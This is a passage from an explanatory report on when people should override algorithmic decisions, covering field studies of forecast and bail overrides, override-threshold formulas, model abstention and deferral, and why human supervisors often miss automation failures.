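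Overrides did raise profitability for parts new to the market, by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The retailer's data contains little sales history for a new part. Manufacturers learn early which parts wear out, because dealers repair cars under warranty and buy the parts from them. The buyers talked to the manufacturers regularly and picked up this private information. New parts made up a small share of the range, so the harm overrides did on older parts outweighed this gain.

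*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a car-parts chain, in which merchants could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to decide what to stock. These were manual corrections rather than overrides. Profit was 4.92% higher than under full automation.

The two trials are only weak evidence that people should correct inputs rather than outputs, because the trials differed in other ways and neither compared the two methods directly. Both covered routine stocking decisions, so they do not show what merchants would do in a crisis.

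Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix shows that, of the 17,476 products in the trial, the top fifth by total margin produced about 97% of the later gain in profit. The merchants' changes slightly reduced profit on some low-margin products. The table gives the average squared forecast error, adjusted for the number of stores.

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
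| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 (could be chance) |

Merchants' overrides more than halved the forecast error for new products. They made no difference to the error for established products, even though merchants changed the forecasts for most of them. Merchants may have taken more care over high-margin products, which would explain why their overrides had different effects on high- and low-margin products.

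### How accurate a correction has to be

Private information alone does not guarantee a better forecast, because a person's changes bring in errors of their own. The appendix to the car-parts study sets out the condition. Let e be the algorithm's error on a product, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let c be the merchant's change to the forecast. The spread of the final errors is then:

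variance of (e + c) = variance of e + variance of c + 2 × covariance of e and c

The variance of c is always positive, so every set of changes adds noise. The changes help only if they tend to oppose the algorithm's errors, making the covariance negative enough to outweigh that noise. In the trial, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and the covariance term removed about 4,130, a net reduction of roughly 1,770.

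The more a planner changes a model's forecasts, the more often the planner must pick the right direction to reduce the mean squared error. Suppose a model is always wrong by 100 units, as often too high as too low, and a planner changes every forecast by 60 units. The error falls to 40 when the planner picks the right direction and rises to 160 when the planner picks the wrong one. The planner must pick the right direction more than 65% of the time to reduce the mean squared error. If the changes are only 20 units, the planner must do so more than 55% of the time.

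Staff therefore need better information to make large changes than small ones, and in practice they seem to have it. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts made during ordinary trading at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, staff had changed 75% of the software's forecasts. At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes lowered the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 points.

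Large changes to forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones achieved little. In a fuller analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) report that small changes often made forecasts worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters make large changes only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Many small changes seemed intended to show that the forecaster had done some work.

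Direction mattered even more. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward changes outside the retailer went the wrong way, such as raising a forecast from 600 to 650 when actual sales turned out to be 580. If the three companies had allowed only downward changes, their improvement would have been over 20 points. But a ban on upward changes would be a poor rule for abnormal conditions, because it would have stopped a grocer from raising its flour forecast in March 2020.

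Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which sales and marketing staff encourage. Another cause is that forecasters confuse what they expect to sell with what they want in stock. At the retailer, upward changes appeared to double the average error from 32% to 65%, but the staff had been estimating how much stock would prevent shortages. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, studied this confusion in a laboratory with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters. When the firm's target for avoiding shortages was high, participants tended to forecast too high during promotions. Such a forecast may lead to a sensible order, but it becomes a mistake if another department adds its own safety stock.

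People are also good at finding reasons for random movements. Fildes and Goodwin retell how, in December 2003, Bloomberg attributed a rise in US government bond prices to the capture of Saddam Hussein and, half an hour later, attributed a fall to the same event. A crisis provides many more such explanations, and a forecaster who follows the news closely can find one to justify almost any change.

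### Why some judges override well

Averages across a workforce can hide large differences between people. In many American courts, software predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial, and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the final decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well judges in one large city did when they overruled the software. The study covers routine bail hearings, with no software fault or sudden change in the defendants.

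A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, it estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. The judge had jailed some of those people, so there was no record of what they would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the study could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

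On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random. The estimates depend on how the missing outcomes are filled in, but several alternative methods gave similar results.

The better and weaker judges overruled the software about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the software did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when they heard that someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent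 offence, becoming much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

That last habit matters under abnormal conditions because they produce many vivid events. An operator who has just dealt with one disastrous order may start to expect disaster from ordinary ones. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they had no more experience on the bench than the others, so a firm selecting for long service would not have found them.

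Judges may also overrule software to avoid blame. A judge may face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, while a needless detention attracts little notice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several places that judges frequently overrule recommendations to release. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because following one gave judges some protection from blame if the decision turned out badly.

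Public pressure does not seem to improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than the person who replaces it. The term comes from experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. Suppose a forecasting model is usually wrong by 10% and a planner by 15%, and a crisis raises the model's error to 30% and the planner's to 40%. A planner who sees the model fail and takes over makes the forecast worse, even though the model is much less accurate than usual.

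The opposite mistake is automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as identifying a fault in a cockpit, and algorithm aversion in predictions of uncertain events, such as sales or a student's grades. Any model that predicts uncertain events will sometimes be wrong, so a person who expects it to be perfect will soon have a reason to stop using it.

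Aversion also appears outside the laboratory. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a study that combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. When forecasts were poor, managers made larger changes to those from AI than to those from a traditional model. A firm that replaces its old forecasting software with AI may therefore see more overrides after a month of poor forecasts, even if the AI is no worse than the old software.

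Giving people some control can reduce their aversion to algorithms. In one of Dietvorst's later experiments, people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could make small changes to its output. This helps keep a good model in use, but Fildes's results suggest that many of the changes will be worthless. People's willingness to accept advice also depends heavily on their confidence in their own judgement, according to *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), and confident people are not always accurate.

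Frequent overrides do not necessarily mean that people have seen the software fail. In 2008, the fashion chain Zara tested software for setting clearance prices and found that it raised revenue by almost 6%. When Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed seven clearance sales and found that managers were still following their old rule of cutting prices according to how long the stock would last.

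Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the software was designed to increase, but this had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Retraining the model would not have fixed the low adherence.

Staff in Allegheny County kept using the scores while some were wrong. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of algorithm aversion because the staff do not seem to have known about the fault. If they had known, they might have stopped trusting the correct scores too.

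### Forecasts made during the pandemic

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a consumer-goods company's forecasts for 1,888 products that it supplied to a large Chinese online retailer. The trial randomly assigned each product to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks: the forecasting system worked alone, forecasters could intervene at two of its six steps, or they could intervene at all six. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience. The results come from the last week, in April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

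The table shows average forecast errors. The 2-week and 13-week forecasts use different measures, so the figures are comparable only across each row.

| Products | Forecast | System alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New | 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established | 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established | 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

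Forecasters who intervened at every step roughly halved the error on long forecasts for established products, but about doubled it for new products. For short forecasts of established products, two opportunities to intervene worked better than six. The figures for new products are the least certain, because forecasters intervened at all six steps for only 269 products, new and established combined, and about a quarter of the whole range was new.

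This trial took place during the pandemic, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a test under disruption, but it is still far from one. Revilla and colleagues compared products and arrangements within a single week. Without the same comparison for a week in 2019, it is unclear whether the forecasters halved the error on established products because they understood the lockdowns or would have done so in a normal spring.

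### What separates good overrides from bad

Car-parts buyers did best with new products, while the forecasters in China did worst with them. The most likely reason is that the buyers had private information from their suppliers, whereas the Chinese system already took in the retailer's own demand signals and planned promotions. A lack of sales history weakens a model but gives the operator no extra knowledge. Similarly, in the first weeks of a crisis, a grocer has a reason to override the forecast if a flour mill has told them it is about to close, but not if they merely feel that times are strange.

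An operator with useful knowledge may still override badly to please someone else. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer in normal trading. Managers overrode the software about 48% of the time, and in 38% of all decisions they did so when they probably should not have. Their overrides helped when a part was new or demand was volatile. Only 7% of overrides reduced the stock in company-owned stores, compared with 37% in stores with independent owners, who wanted to save cash. Many of the parts that managers left out of the independent stores would probably have sold. The same managers used the same software for both kinds of store, so the difference probably came from the pressure on them.

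Override rates don't distinguish good overrides from bad ones, since the best and worst judges in Angelova and colleagues' study intervened at similar rates. Zalando's method of ranking overrides by predicted profit works better, but it depends on a roughly accurate forecast. Suppose a lockdown ends demand for party dresses while the software still forecasts strong sales at full price. It would rate a manager's steep discount as a costly mistake and block it, even though the manager was right. The ranking works in normal trading because the model is reliable enough to assess managers' decisions, which is no longer true in abnormal conditions.

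The hotline workers in Allegheny County could hear the caller and read the original records, so they had evidence that did not depend on the faulty calculation. An operator who sees only the system's output and a summary of its inputs has no such evidence, and can do little more than guess whether a surprising output is an error or reflects a real change.

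## When should an operator override the system?

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a certain man will go to the cinema tonight. Suppose it puts the chance at 90%. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should disregard the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

The observer is certain that the man has a broken leg and almost certain that it will keep him from the cinema. Broken legs are too rare for the formula's data to show this effect. This is the strongest kind of private information, and it justifies an override. Meehl nevertheless advised people to depart from a formula very seldom, because they see such exceptions too often. Even rain or the man looking tired can feel like a reason to expect one.

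Overriding a good formula for weak reasons makes predictions less accurate. Suppose the formula is right on 90 of 100 evenings. The observer overrules it on 20 of the 100, twice because the man has a broken leg and 18 times because he looks tired. If looking tired has no bearing on his plans, the observer corrects three or four errors but spoils 16 or 17 correct predictions, so accuracy falls from 90% to about 77%.

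### A threshold for overriding

Operators are rarely as sure as Meehl's observer, so they need a rule that works with probabilities. Let p be the chance that the system is now wrong, L the loss if it is wrong and nobody intervenes, and c the cost of a needless override. Leaving the system alone costs p × L on average. If an override prevents the whole loss, overriding costs only (1 − p) × c, the price of the occasions when the system was right. Overriding is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

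override when p > c ÷ (L + c)

Suppose a wholesaler's software orders a lorry-load of flowers for a public holiday, and a manager suspects that the government is about to ban gatherings. Unsold flowers would cost the firm $10,000, while cancelling a good order would cost it $2,000 in lost profit. The manager should cancel if the chance of a ban is above 2,000 ÷ 12,000, or about 17%. A 20% chance is therefore enough, even though the order is probably right. If half the flowers are already on the road and cancelling would save only $5,000, the threshold rises to 2,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 29%.

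Doctors have long used the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which recommends treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Substituting L for B and c for H gives c ÷ (L + c).

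People's intuitive thresholds can be far from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before doctors will treat it. Most doctors said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, whereas calculations based on the harms of the disease and the drugs put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. Doctors may give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. In a Rwandan study, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The doctors may also have been allowing for real burdens that the formula leaves out, such as crowded clinics.

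An operator might hesitate over a $2,000 cancellation for similar reasons, although the sales planners and judges in field studies mostly intervened too often. Writing down L and c before a crisis guards against both mistakes.

Estimating p is harder. The system's average error rate is only a starting point, because p is the chance that this output is wrong under present conditions. An alarm raises p, but perhaps not by much. If 27% of a detector's alarms are real and the system always fails in abnormal conditions, p after an alarm is about 27%. That justifies cancelling the flowers at the 17% threshold but not at the 29% one. If the system fails on only half of abnormal days, p is about 14% and the order should stand at either threshold.

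### Irreversible harm, delay and a poor alternative

L is very large when the harm is irreversible. With L at $1 million and c still at $2,000, the threshold drops to 0.2%, so even a slight suspicion justifies an override. But sometimes the override itself is irreversible. A firm that ends a contract with its only supplier because of a doubtful forecast may not get the supplier back, so c is large and the operator needs much stronger evidence.

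Choosing a reversible option over a permanent one leaves time to learn more. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what a decision-maker can learn by delaying an irreversible commitment, and the OECD traces the concept to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. For the flower wholesaler, this might mean asking the supplier to hold the order overnight while the manager calls the city council.

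As de Rooij and colleagues explain for medical tests, the option of checking first splits the single threshold in two. Let d be the share of wrong outputs that the check catches and s the share of right outputs that it clears:

check first, rather than leave alone, when p > (1 − s)c ÷ [(1 − s)c + dL]

override without checking when p > sc ÷ [sc + (1 − d)L]

If the call to the council costs nothing and gives the right answer 90% of the time in either case, the manager should let the order go when p is below about 2%, cancel it at once when p is above about 64%, and make the call when p is in between. Delay narrows the range in which the call is worth making. If waiting costs $500, that range is about 8% to 46%, and if waiting costs more than about $1,330, the call is never worth making.

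Doctors also act on weaker evidence when delay is dangerous. In a South African study from the same review, clinicians decided what to do for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their treatment threshold was 70% to 80% for stable patients without suspected meningitis. It was 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient, and almost zero for an unstable patient who might have tuberculous meningitis.

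The rule so far assumes that the person who takes over will decide correctly. Let h be the chance that they do, and suppose that their mistakes cost as much as the system's. When the system is wrong, the override now saves L only a fraction h of the time. When the system is right, it costs c and, with probability 1 − h, L as well. The rule becomes:

override when p > [c + (1 − h)L] ÷ (L + c)

For the flower order, a manager who is right 80% of the time should wait until p exceeds 33% before overriding the system, and one who is right 60% of the time should wait until it exceeds 50%. A crisis can lower h as well as raise p, because the manager, like the system, may never have seen a ban on gatherings.

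Under normal conditions, human judgment is often less accurate than experts suppose. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies from 56 years of research that compared mental health practitioners' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In the most stringent group of studies, the formulas were 13% more accurate. This is a reason to doubt human judgment under normal conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about abnormal ones, when the formula may be out of date.

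### Overriding, correcting or suspending

The same reasoning helps an operator choose how much of the system to change. Suppose a shop's software orders 1,000 products a day and each wrong order costs $100. Staff can check an order for $10 and correct any error. If the errors share a cause, such as a forecast that assumes restaurants are open, staff can correct that assumption for $2,000 and remove 80% of the losses. They can also suspend the software and place small daily orders instead, which avoids the losses from wrong orders but adds $20 in delivery costs for each order the software would have got right.

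| Response | Cost if 2% of orders are wrong | If 30% are wrong | If 80% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | $2,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Check every product and override errors | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Correct the shared assumption | $2,400 | $8,000 | $18,000 |
| Suspend and use the fallback | $19,600 | $14,000 | $4,000 |

Leaving the system alone is cheapest when errors are rare, correcting the assumption when they are fairly common, and suspension when most orders are wrong. With these figures, suspension costs less than doing nothing once more than 17% of orders are wrong, because $100 and $20 are in the same ratio as $10,000 and $2,000. It costs less than correcting the assumption only when more than 45% of orders are wrong.

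Single overrides look poor in the table because staff have to search all 1,000 products for the errors. But if a flour mill has told staff about its closure, they already know which 20 orders are wrong and can change them for $200. Single overrides therefore suit an operator who knows exactly which decisions are wrong. A correction suits one who knows the cause, and suspension is for widespread errors that nobody can yet explain. An operator can also suspend only part of a system, such as the orders for fresh food.

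Learning theorists have studied a similar choice. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) contrasts methods that refuse individual cases with methods that may reject an entire new dataset. It also explains that refusal is necessary because, without assumptions about how the world may change, engineers cannot guarantee good results from a system that must answer every case.

### Letting the model hand over

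Some systems are designed to call a person when needed. The simplest method is abstention, in which the model attaches a confidence to each answer and the software withholds any answer whose confidence is below a set level. If a mistake costs $10,000 and each handover costs $2,000 in delay and staff time, the software should hand over when the chance of error exceeds 20%, or when confidence is below 80%. This calculation includes the $2,000 for every handover, even those that prevent a mistake. Counting only the unnecessary handovers would lower the error threshold to about 17%.

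Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the confidence a system needs to answer never lowers the accuracy of its remaining answers, provided that no band of answers is more accurate on average than the answers with higher confidence. This condition held in a test on 10,000 hospital stays, where software had to assign each patient to one of 12 care pathways. The software was right 35% of the time when it answered every case, and 86% of the time when it answered only those with a confidence of at least 0.6. Only 8% of cases met that threshold, which left staff with the other 92%.

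Unlike abstention, a method called learning to defer takes account of who receives the case. Engineers train the system on past cases that record both the correct answer and a human expert's answer, so that it learns where it and the expert each tend to go wrong. Under the ideal rule set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the system hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. This is the override rule above with c set to zero. For example, the system would keep a case if it was 70% likely to be right and the doctor on duty 60%, but hand it over if those figures were 90% and 95%.

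Most versions treat the expert's reliability as fixed, although people tire. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system therefore considers the expert's recent record as well as the case itself. On chest X-rays, it raised a score from 0.79 to 0.84. The score measures how well patients with a condition are distinguished from those without it, and 0.5 is chance. However, the radiologist in that test was simulated, with exaggerated tiredness. When the researchers replayed real answers from three people labelling photographs, the gains over the usual method were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest could have been due to chance.

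A system that rarely hands cases to a tired expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered, because it receives the expert's answers only on those cases. Occasionally handing over extra cases could solve this. The experiments changed the expert but not the task, so they do not show how the method would perform if a crisis changed both.

### Why confidence misleads in unfamiliar cases

Abstention and learning to defer both rely on the model's estimate of its own reliability, which comes from the same past data as its answers. If a shop has thousands of records of party-dress sales, a confidence measure based on the number of records will stay high even when a lockdown cancels every party.

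Doku distinguished uncertainty caused by missing data from uncertainty caused by a changed world, and tested both on 100,000 film ratings. In the first two rows of the table, confidence depends on how many ratings the model had for the film or the viewer. The figures are the typical error in the predictions left after the software withheld the least confident ones.

| Test | None withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld |
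|---|---|---|---|
| New viewers | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, agreement of five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

For new viewers, withholding more predictions kept reducing the error. For ratings from a later period, it reduced the error at first and then increased it, because a long record of someone's old tastes does not make predictions reliable once those tastes change. Measuring confidence by how closely five separately trained models agreed worked much better. All the differences are small and come from the ordinary passage of time, so they indicate the direction of the problem more than its size in a crisis.

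Harsher tests produced larger failures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear pictures to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest, yet the models remained overconfident. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers helped less as the cloud thickened and eventually made no difference. For the most overconfident models, it lowered accuracy.

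A person would have seen the cloud at a glance, but standard repairs did little to correct the models' overconfidence. One method, which rescales all of a model's confidences by a single factor fitted on clear pictures, left the gap between confidence and accuracy almost unchanged under moderate cloud. Another roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the gap on clear pictures. Combining several models helped only partly, perhaps because Lehmann and colleagues built each group on one shared image model, so its members made similar mistakes.

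Learning to defer has failed in a similar way. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, on a collection of about 101,000 retinal photographs. When they added visual noise to the test pictures, one of two learned methods handed over cases the model had classified correctly and kept those it had misclassified. The method had learned to hand over pictures of diseased eyes whether or not the model could classify them. Some simpler methods, which hand over a case when the model's uncertainty is high, performed better. On real photographs from an unfamiliar camera, none of the models classified well enough to make testing handover worthwhile. An operator in that position should suspend the model, because handing over selected cases would not make up for its poor classification.

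Large general-purpose models have a related weakness. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that cutting the number of video frames shown to Google's Gemini by two-thirds shifted its confidence only modestly, even though it had much less evidence.

Better measures of confidence may help. According to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), the best possible score compares how common a case is among those the model gets right with how common it is among those it gets wrong. The paper proposes approximating this by distance from known examples. But in a new crisis, there are few recorded mistakes to compare with. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that models became "over-confidently wrong" as data shifted further from the training data, and advises pairing abstention with safeguards such as a separate detector of these shifts. A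 model's confidence is useful for sorting hard cases from easy ones under normal conditions, but detecting abnormal conditions requires a separate signal.

### A procedure agreed in advance

An operator in a crisis has little time to work out p, L and c, so a firm should settle what it can beforehand. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, where software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of collisions and suggests routes that avoid them. A controller who doubts a suggestion can adjust it, replace it, or ask a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff to verify it. If the danger looks serious, controllers can switch off particular functions, work by hand for a time and call technical support. Gaube and colleagues give no figures for how many errors this oversight catches, but most of these measures would suit less dangerous systems too.

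An override procedure begins with triggers that staff can recognise without debate. For a grocer's ordering software, these might be a government order closing restaurants, or forecast-error alarms on more than 5% of products in a day. Either should be enough alone, since the government order may come days before sales change. The larger the possible loss, the lower the firm should set the alarm level, even though this causes more false alarms.

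The first action should be easy to reverse, because staff know least at the start. The grocer might hold any order that differs by more than half from last week's until a person has checked it, and let the rest through. Stopping the system is not always safe. Aircraft in the air still need guidance if the main system becomes unusable, so many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup that does just enough for every aircraft to land.

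The first action also needs a time limit, say 48 hours, for the same reason that a bank's adjustment needs a review date. The firm must decide what happens if nobody acts before the limit passes. A temporary rise in advertising bids should end automatically, because it wastes money every hour if people forget about it. But a suspended medical model should stay off until someone decides what to do with it, because switching it back on without examining it could do more harm than leaving it off for another day.

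Air traffic systems log every action a controller takes, including conversations with pilots, but the grocer's record could be shorter. It should hold the software's order, the operator's order, the reason for the change and the operator's estimate of p at the time. Staff can later compare the estimates with what happened. If operators put the chance of error at 30% and the software was wrong in only 5% of those cases, they are overestimating how often unusual circumstances make the software wrong.

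Staff should return control to the software when it passes a test, not just because the news is calm. The software can keep calculating orders that nobody sends, and staff can compare them with actual demand. The number of consecutive correct orders they need depends on the error-rate threshold. If the software were still wrong 17% of the time, it would get 17 orders in a row right less than 5% of the time, so such a run is fair evidence that the error rate is lower. For a threshold of 0.2%, the run would have to be about 1,500 orders. These figures assume that errors occur independently, but errors tend to cluster in a crisis, so a cautious firm would require a longer run.

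The standard for restoring a system should also be stricter than the standard for suspending it. If the grocer suspends the software at an estimated error rate of 17% and restores it at 16%, small fluctuations will switch it on and off. If the grocer instead waits for an estimate below 10%, the software must first get 29 orders in a row right. If engineers changed the software while it was suspended, it needs a new trial. Gaube and colleagues report that changes to air traffic systems often go through several weeks of simulation without an incident before controllers use them.

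The test has to cover whatever went wrong. The grocer should return the other products to automatic ordering first and test the disrupted ones separately, because twenty-nine good orders for light bulbs are no evidence that the software can forecast demand for flour.

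## Do people supervising automation notice when it fails?

A firm can have a good override procedure and never use it because nobody notices that the system has failed. In experiments with doctors, drivers and students, many people followed a failing system even with the evidence of its failure in front of them. Part of the explanation is that automation changes the operator's job.

### Bainbridge's argument

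The classic account is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which often include the rare and difficult cases. Operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

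Taking over from automation requires skill, and skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner and will also struggle to tell whether the process is swinging because of the fault or because of their own clumsy control. The operator has to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

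Operators' knowledge of a process also fades when they only supervise it, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without that knowledge.

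Studies dating back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller that keeps opening a valve to make up for a slow leak will hold the pressure steady until the valve is fully open.

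Bainbridge's last point is that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". A firm installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does. The person checking them cannot repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier studies and examples from industry, and reports no new experiment. Slower work such as demand forecasting gives people more time to understand the situation, but they still lose skill and knowledge. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who did catch some wrong scores, had also learned their work before the software was introduced.

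### Complacency and bias

Checking a reliable system rarely finds an error. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each check takes two minutes, a person spends about 33 hours on checks for every error found. An operator with other work to do will be tempted to check less, a tendency called automation complacency.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also found that experts show automation bias, that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

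Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and people could check its diagnosis against the system's readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another. Most of them had not checked every reading needed to verify the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues' own results suggest that some people also follow a wrong diagnosis because they discount a reading that contradicts it, and others because they look at the reading without taking it in. Reminding people to check the readings would help only those who had not looked at them.

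Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from about 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the result measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, and a real tool might make fewer or different mistakes.

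### A trial with 48 physicians

Those radiologists faced occasional errors from a tool that was otherwise sound. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the tool itself breaks down. Participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

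Half the physicians saw the AI's advice before they classified a recording. The other half classified it first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. This second arrangement, known as cognitive forcing, is a common remedy for automation bias because it makes people think about the case before they see an answer that might sway them.

The physicians' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Some physicians classified the recordings before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of these initial answers did not fall significantly, so the advice, not harder recordings, was making their answers worse.

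Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than the person alone. The physicians missed the first standard while the AI was reliable, since they scored lower than the AI's 90%. They missed the second once the AI became unreliable, since they scored lower than they did unaided.

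Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians' 58% accuracy means they accepted wrong advice 42% of the time. Those who classified cases before seeing the advice accepted it more often in that block (48% of cases) than those who saw the advice first (35%).

Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

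A simple calculation shows how many disagreements with the AI a physician could have noticed. Suppose a physician working alone reads 80% of the recordings correctly, and that the physician's mistakes are independent of the AI's. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 60% | 4.4 |
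| 3 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 8.0 |

Disagreements rose by less than two in ten from the first block to the second, which a busy person could easily put down to chance. The last block is harder to attribute to chance, because if the AI had been 96% accurate, eight or more disagreements in ten recordings would happen less than once in 5,000 blocks.

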